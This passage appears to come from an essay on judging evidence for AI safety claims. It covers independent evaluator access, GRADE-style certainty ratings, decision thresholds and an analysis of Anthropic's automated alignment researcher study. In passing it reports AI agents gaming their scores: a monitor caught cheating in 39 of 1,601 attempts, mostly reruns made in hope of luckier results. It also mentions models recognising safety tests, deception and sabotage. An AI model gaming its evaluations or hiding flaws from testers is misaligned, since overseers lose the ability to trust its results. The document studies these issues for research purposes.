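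Separating the measurer from the developer is also harder with AI models than with education programmes. When developers of education programmes reported inflated effects, independent researchers could buy the programme and test it, but nobody outside an AI developer can test a model before release without the developer's permission. An outsider can still provide partial separation by choosing the items, grading the responses and writing the report.

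Finally, other researchers should be able to replicate the result. If the developer has withdrawn the original model, researchers can test only its successor, and a different result might reflect the new model rather than an error in the first study. Developers could avoid this by keeping old versions available. A claim about a training method is easier to replicate, because another team can try the method on a different model.

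Replication seems to be rare in AI alignment research, though the evidence is thin. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie concludes that such verification can't be common. But the 95% interval for the share of papers citing it extends to 27.8%, and Navaie was the only rater. A new paper can also rarely cite a replication of itself, so looking for replications in later work would be a fairer test.

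### Public, controlled and restricted claims

Secrecy is sometimes justified, but it should limit what a developer can claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS apply this principle to papers claiming that an advanced AI model is safe enough, adequately protected or below some threshold of danger. Authors would list every such claim and assign each to one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who can check the materials | What the claim can support |
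|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the organisation | Background only, not a decision to release |

They illustrate the tiers with an invented model. The claim that safety training raised the model's refusal rate on a public test from 71% to 94% is public. The claim that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 internal prompts is controlled. The claim that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation in incidents is restricted, so readers could treat it as context but not as a reason to release the model.

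Each claim also needs a scope statement giving the version tested, the test environment, the safeguards in place and the remaining uncertainty. This would prevent a developer from describing a model itself as safe after testing it with all its safeguards on. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier and would flag any numerical safety claim without a confidence interval.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* is a position paper. It argues for a policy and doesn't test whether the policy would make published claims more accurate. It answers five objections:

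| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Some safety information is too sensitive to release | A confidential panel can check it, as ethics boards check medical research |
| AI companies don't need a conference's approval | They submit papers because peer review adds legitimacy |
| Strict rules would drive companies away | A company that can't allow even confidential review should make a weaker claim |
| Models behave differently in real use | Scope statements make the difference visible |
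| Panels may leak secrets or favour companies | Fixed terms, access logs and a ban on members who worked with the authors in the past five years reduce the risk |

The replies to the second and third objections are the least convincing. Developers usually justify a release in a system card, which no conference reviews, so strict rules at NeurIPS might lead them to publish fewer papers. The trial panel would also review at most five papers a year. But the first stage only adds questions to the author checklist, and any reader can already ask the same questions about a system card.

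Vishwarupe and colleagues say their list of claims aligns with STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in AI model reports. STREAM addresses the developer's own report, where safety gains usually first appear. But a developer can report a weak test completely, so a reporting standard can't replace an outside check.

Navaie's broader proposal has eight principles for research on AI safety and alignment, a scoring guide, four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding when information is too dangerous to share. Under it, claims should have stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. Navaie reports good agreement between raters who scored eight papers (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That suggests people can apply the guide consistently, but it doesn't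 show that papers with high scores are more accurate. Navaie says the proposal is meant to make claims checkable, not to certify that a system is safe.

### Outside checks in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Anthropic gave METR private evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR published its review and tried to indicate which conclusions depended on this evidence. Readers could tell which conclusions required trust in METR, but couldn't check the evidence behind them.

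OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Neither could inspect the other's training data. The testers had not developed the models they tested, but they were competitors of the developers and used tests they had built while working on their own models.

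The investigation of the Hugging Face incident went deeper but was rushed. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

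METR had more time for its November 2026 report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. It received about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates, and METR's own team disagreed about some points. Readers need the redacted details to judge how precise the estimated twofold effect size is.

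By then, developers had promised outsiders much more access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". That month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

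Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and added METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The most complete terms for the OpenAI pilots are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the excerpts that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

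| Evaluator | What it can see | Who pays | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like access" | METR, under the September plan | Results of its risk assessments |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic | No settled reporting standard in September |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | OpenAI provides computing power | Two reports, subject to redactions |
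| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected internal tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | One report, subject to redactions, with no results for internal-only models |

The OpenAI pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what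 the assessors investigate.

The publication terms matter as much as the access. Transluce agreed before it started not to publish results for internal-only models. This rule doesn't depend on what Transluce finds, but it means readers won't see results for models that OpenAI's staff may already be using. Redactions could depend on the findings, because OpenAI requests them after reading the report. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

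Both organisations may tell readers how such limits affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms help readers recognise when a report is incomplete, though they can't restore the missing evidence.

### Independence and time

On the day Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and other experts published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says an evaluator should control its own report and have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Accenture doesn't meet the second condition. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, it already had a multiyear partnership with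 Anthropic that involves training 30,000 people to use Claude. A harsh report could damage a product Accenture helps to sell.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. A shared fund would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one company, but each company would still control access to its own models.

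METR takes no payment from AI companies and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to a METR funding update. It still has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that it gets free use of their products and access to unreleased models. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, a system safety specialist, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Requiring evaluators to have no connections could therefore exclude most of the qualified people. The letter's call for several evaluators at each company is more realistic, provided they don't all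 depend on the same funders and contacts.

An independent evaluator can still have too little time to test a model properly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra but got only four business days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests, and a reader who saw only "independently evaluated" wouldn't know that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power. He wants laws to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

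### What access can achieve

Anthropic argues that outsiders should see information that it can't publish because the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The outsiders would then report evidence and reasoned conclusions to the public, which gives readers more than the company's own word. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that if evaluators publish only an overall judgement, nobody can tell whether they investigated well. She worked on METR's Hugging Face report and writes in a personal capacity.

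Cotra also thinks that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants investigators to form hypotheses, gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate. She admits METR's own report fell short of this, because it described the methods but left out the prompts and code.

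How much a confidential audit is worth depends partly on the kind of claim being checked. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran 40 tests and reported all 40, and readers lose little by not seeing the files. If the claim is that a model no longer deceives users, experts may disagree about what the same transcripts show, so a private verdict is much weaker evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Evaluators may also find problems that the company then ignores, so the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looks at public evidence of how companies respond to evaluations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

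### When a decision can't wait

Acting on an unreviewed result is sometimes right, as it was when doctors used dexamethasone. A developer that finds its agents attacking outside systems shouldn't wait for peer review before stopping them. A pause is also easy to reverse if the finding turns out to be wrong.

Releasing a model takes better evidence than holding it back. Suppose one in ten models of a certain kind has a dangerous flaw, and releasing a flawed model does 50 times as much harm as needlessly holding back a sound one. Release is then worthwhile only if the odds of a flaw are below 1 to 50. Before any safety report, the odds are 1 to 9, so to justify release, a clean report would have to be at least 5.6 (50/9) times as likely for a sound model as for a flawed one.

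An internal report may be unable to provide that much evidence. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of getting a clean report, because it recognised the tests or the developer left out the bad results. The five-to-one limit calculated earlier then applies, and the odds of a flaw fall only to 1 to 45. If outside checks reduce that chance to 5%, the odds could fall as low as 1 to 180.

Much weaker evidence can justify a delay. If one in 100 models had such a flaw, the odds of a flaw would start at 1 to 99, and the developer could release the model by default. A warning twice as likely for a flawed model as for one without the flaw would raise the odds to 2 to 99, just enough to justify holding the model back.

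These numbers are invented, and a different ratio of harms can change the answer. If releasing a flawed model were only five times as harmful as holding back a sound one, the starting odds of 1 to 9 would already be low enough to justify release. Delay can also be dangerous when customers are using an older model with a worse flaw. The developer might then reasonably release the new model to a small group while outsiders finish testing, as long as it can still withdraw it. It can't withdraw a model after publishing the weights, the files that let anyone run a copy.

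## Combine the checks and state the claim

A reported effect often passes some checks and fails others. A developer may measure a safety gain precisely but with a test it built itself, or publish every result of a test that hardly resembles real use. A short written judgement that gives its reasons is more useful than a score with one point per check, because the score hides these differences. A sound study that nobody has repeated and a study whose data may not exist could both score three out of four, but if the data don't exist, the second study's three points are meaningless.

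### GRADE

Medicine has a widely used system for this, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates how certain we can be about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Raters then check for five kinds of problem and lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious one. GRADE was designed for medical evidence, so the last column of this table is an adaptation.

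| Reason to lower certainty | Medical example | Equivalent for an AI safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which drug they were taking | The grader favours the new version's style |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree for no clear reason | The gain appears on one benchmark but not on similar ones |
| Indirectness | The trials enrolled adults, but the patient is a child | The test used short chats, but the product works alone for hours |
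| Imprecision | The interval includes both benefit and harm | The interval includes both a large gain and none |
| Publication bias | Small negative trials seem to be missing | The developer may have left out unfavourable tests |

Raters can also raise the certainty of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made it look smaller.

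Neither list includes publication status. Publication bias concerns missing studies, not whether a journal reviewed the available ones. A large randomised trial with a narrow interval and no serious flaws could keep its high rating as a preprint, while a peer-reviewed observational study would usually start at low. Suppose a drug's maker has posted four small trials and registered two more that it never reported. The evidence starts at high, drops to moderate because the interval is wide, and then to low because of the missing trials.

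GRADE rates each outcome separately, so the same trials can provide high certainty about pain relief and low certainty about side effects. Raters explain each reduction in certainty, so a reader can disagree with one and keep the rest. Different raters can still reach different ratings, and they have to avoid penalising one flaw under two headings. GRADE has no separate heading for studies that share authors, so a reader has to check for that separately.

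### Four levels of verification

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a scale for a different question, which is how far outsiders can check a study:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | The researchers report which open-science practices they followed, and how |
| 2. Sharing | They put the data, code and materials where others can use them |
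| 3. Verification | An independent party confirms that the materials are complete, that the code produces the reported results, and that any registration came before data collection |
| 4. Repeatability | Independent researchers repeat the analysis, try other reasonable analyses, or collect new data |

The three checks at Level 4 can give different results. The guidelines cite work by Aczel and colleagues in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. A reanalysis can therefore confirm that a treatment helps but produce a different effect size.

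A higher level justifies a stronger claim only if the study is otherwise sound. Someone can rerun the code of a bad test and get the same misleading answer. Under GRADE, the study would still lose certainty for indirectness or risk of bias. The guidelines cover trials with human participants, not benchmark tests, and nobody has yet shown that following them improves research. The four levels are still a useful checklist for other AI studies.

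### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August 2026. Another version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is on the preprint server arXiv. The study tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

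For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it down before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could build on one another's results but never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one more benchmark hidden for each behaviour.

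Chen and colleagues report the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%, and so does one that improves from 96% to 99%. The combined result is the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scores zero, although the ordinary average would be 53%.

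According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. On deception, they closed 82% in one run and averaged 85% over several. Six human researchers closed an average of 20%.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not test or revise it. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had only one attempt. They add that the agents' figure is biased upwards, because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

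The number of attempts matters even without noise. If the agents' and humans' ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 agent ideas would usually beat the best of four or five human ideas, and would do so on all seven behaviours about 82% of the time. The result shows that a large automated search can outperform a few untested proposals, but it is weak evidence about who has better ideas.

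The 85% and 20% figures for deception also aren't directly comparable, because 85% is the average of each run's best method and 20% is the average of all the human ideas. Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic says Claude's best deception method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. That means the best human idea closed roughly 62% to 71% of the gap, depending on which run the comparison refers to and whether the 20% is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points.

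### Weigh the evidence for the claim

The hidden benchmarks are better evidence than the headline scores, because the agents could not search for methods that happened to do well on them. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. If training had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 1,000 times. This is good evidence that the methods help, but not of how much they help. The hidden benchmarks also varied in difficulty, and those for power seeking and privacy were unused parts of benchmarks that the agents were already optimising.

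An experiment with a single benchmark shows why the variety mattered. When agents optimised only one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), they closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, they widened the gap by 12% on one and closed 2% of it on the other.

Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with another and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The reported deception method lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.7 (95% interval about 5.0 to 6.3). If 1 is a perfect score, that closes about 28% of the gap, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the ranking did just as well. On prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, closing about 86% of the gap. Petri and the benchmarks use scales too different for an exact comparison, but the deception result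 is a good reason not to describe the 82% as a general fall in deception.

Anthropic also says in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each method passed the study's check because the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. The ten results aren't independent trials, because they share test questions and some share a starting model. Still, anyone who counts ten improvements out of ten in the methods' favour should also count these ten declines against them.

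In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 was optimising the same Petri audit that produced both scores, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. The released version presumably had neither advantage.

| Check | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The headline score is the best of about 150. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. | How far the winning scores would fall on new questions, and how much cheating the monitor missed |
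| Measurement | The methods improved results on hidden benchmarks and nearly all the Petri comparisons. | Whether users would see the same gains, and whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks |
| Uncertainty | Benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, and the deception result held up over several runs. | How well the human researchers would have done if they could revise their ideas |
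| Independence | The code is public, and the five small models came from other developers. | Whether a team without ties to Anthropic, using another company's model as the judge, would get the same results |

Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, looked for cheating, and both ran and judged the Petri conversations. A blind spot they share could therefore affect several stages of the study.

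*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reported that Claude agents outperformed humans, but on a different alignment problem. Two of its five authors also wrote the new paper, and both studies came from Anthropic's research programme, so the earlier result doesn't independently confirm the new one. The Decoder reported that the earlier study's gains vanished in production.

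It is more accurate to report the 82% with its limitations than to replace it with a lower figure. The number of attempts alone doesn't determine how large the selection bias is, and there is no sound basis for converting benchmark results into rates of deception among real users.

A reader using GRADE's labels might have moderate certainty that the methods reduce the measured behaviours in small models, low certainty that they would do so in a product, and very low certainty that Claude has better research ideas than experts. A single rating for the whole paper would be too low for the first claim or too high for the last.

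### Let the decision set the standard

How certain a reader has to be depends on what they will do with the result. Suppose a developer has a new safety training method that did well in an internal report. After considering all the checks, it thinks there is a 20% chance that the method has a serious flaw. It can release the model, test it further or abandon the method. These costs are invented:

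- Releasing a model with the flaw costs 100.
- Abandoning a sound method costs 10.
- Further testing costs 2, always passes a sound method and catches 90% of flawed ones.

If the method is flawed, testing first costs 2 plus a 10% chance of losing 100, or 12.

| Action | Loss if sound (80%) | Loss if flawed (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Test first | 2 | 12 | 4 |
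| Abandon | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The developer should test further. The evidence is good enough to justify spending another 2 on testing the method, but much too weak for release. With these costs, immediate release is best only if the chance of a flaw is below about 2%, and abandoning the method is best only if that chance is above 40%.

The same evidence could justify using the method immediately if the developer wanted it only for a research model in a closed laboratory, where a flaw would cause a loss of 5 instead of 100. Using it now would then have an expected loss of 1, compared with 2.1 for testing first. Whether a result is reliable enough therefore depends on what it will be used for.

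### Hazards and their absence

Showing that a model can do something dangerous takes a different kind of evidence from showing that it can't. One well-documented case of an AI agent breaking into another company's systems shows that such a break-in is possible, but a thousand tests without a break-in are evidence only about the conditions tested.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give a reason to be especially careful when AI agents do safety research. Even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, the results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model believing they had made it safe. The abstract on the UK AI Security Institute's website adds that correct results could also be combined into an overconfident assessment. Chen and colleagues limit their claim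 partly for this reason, since their agents worked on failures with existing benchmarks, which excludes any failure that nobody has thought to measure.

A lower threshold for hazards risks excusing weak but alarming claims, because a frightening result can bring an evaluator attention and funding, or make a developer's product look powerful. False alarms also do harm. Suppose each warning leads to a pause that does 2 units of harm, an unaddressed hazard does 100, and the pause always prevents it. Acting on twenty warnings that each have a 0.5% chance of being right would do 40 units of harm and prevent an expected 10.

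The threshold should therefore be lower for precautions than for beliefs. In the example above, a 5% chance of a serious hazard can justify a short pause, because 5% of 100 is more than 2, but not a claim that the hazard exists. Someone reporting a dangerous capability should describe how many attempts it took, what instructions the model had and who checked the result, as they would for a safety gain.

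### Word the claim

The trial guidelines recommend a sentence that names the participants, their AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison and the study period. It ends with where the finding may not apply. A claim that doesn't fit in such a sentence probably goes beyond what the study found.

A claim of a safety gain should also state the source's status and any independent check. The first example below uses the chatbot from the earlier calculations, and the follow-up results in the other two are invented.

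| Strength | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Weak | "In an internal report that nobody outside the company has checked, a chatbot failed on 5% of 500 harmful requests after extra training, compared with 8% before. The fall was 3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.3). The company chose the test and may have tried other versions." |
| Moderate | "A preprint reports that extra training reduced a chatbot's failures on harmful requests. An outside evaluator compared the same two versions on 1,000 new requests and found a fall of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.1). Nobody has tested whether this holds in ordinary use." |
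| Strong | "Three teams that share no staff or data with the developer compared the chatbot before and after extra training, on 3,000 new requests in total. Failures fell by 2.4 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.3). Two of the studies are peer reviewed and one is a preprint." |

The weakest claim has the largest effect, which is common when the first report is also the most selected. The strong wording still states the size of the gain and the kind of request, because three careful studies of harmful requests provide no evidence about deception, for example.

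The deception result could read: "In a preprint by researchers working with Anthropic, a training method devised by Claude agents lowered a small model's deception score in simulated conversations from 7.5 to 5.7 out of 10 (95% interval for the second score about 5.0 to 6.3). Another Claude model judged the conversations." This wording is less exciting but much more informative than "AI closed 82% of the deception gap".

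### Revise the claim when the evidence changes

A new version of a paper may change the wording, the numbers or both. The blog version of Chen and colleagues' paper has "Reliably" in its title. The arXiv version, which appears to be the later one, drops that word and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. It also changes "preserves general capability" to "largely preserves". The figures for the human comparison are the same in both. Anyone who has quoted the blog version can keep those figures but should soften the claim.

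A failed replication is usually a reason to lower the estimate rather than immediately reverse the conclusion. Suppose another team repeats the chatbot comparison and finds a gain of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.83, after an original gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1.18. Neither the new result nor the difference between the two studies (2.5 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 5.3) is significant. Weighting the two results by precision gives a gain of 1.3 points, with an interval from about 0 to 2.7. If the original developer reported the best of many versions, the replication alone is the safer estimate.

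If a paper was retracted because its data were unreliable, the reader should remove its result and recalculate any average that included it, as researchers did after the ivermectin preprint was withdrawn. The reader should also recheck other studies that relied on the same data. A retraction over a copyright dispute may leave the effect size untouched, so it is worth checking the notice for the reason.

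A result can become irrelevant when the model it describes is replaced. "Version 2 failed on 5% of these requests" is still true after version 3 comes out, but it isn't evidence that version 3 does equally well. A claim about a training method may stay relevant longer if other teams find that the method works on several models. Including the model version and test date in the original sentence lets later readers see which kind of claim it was.
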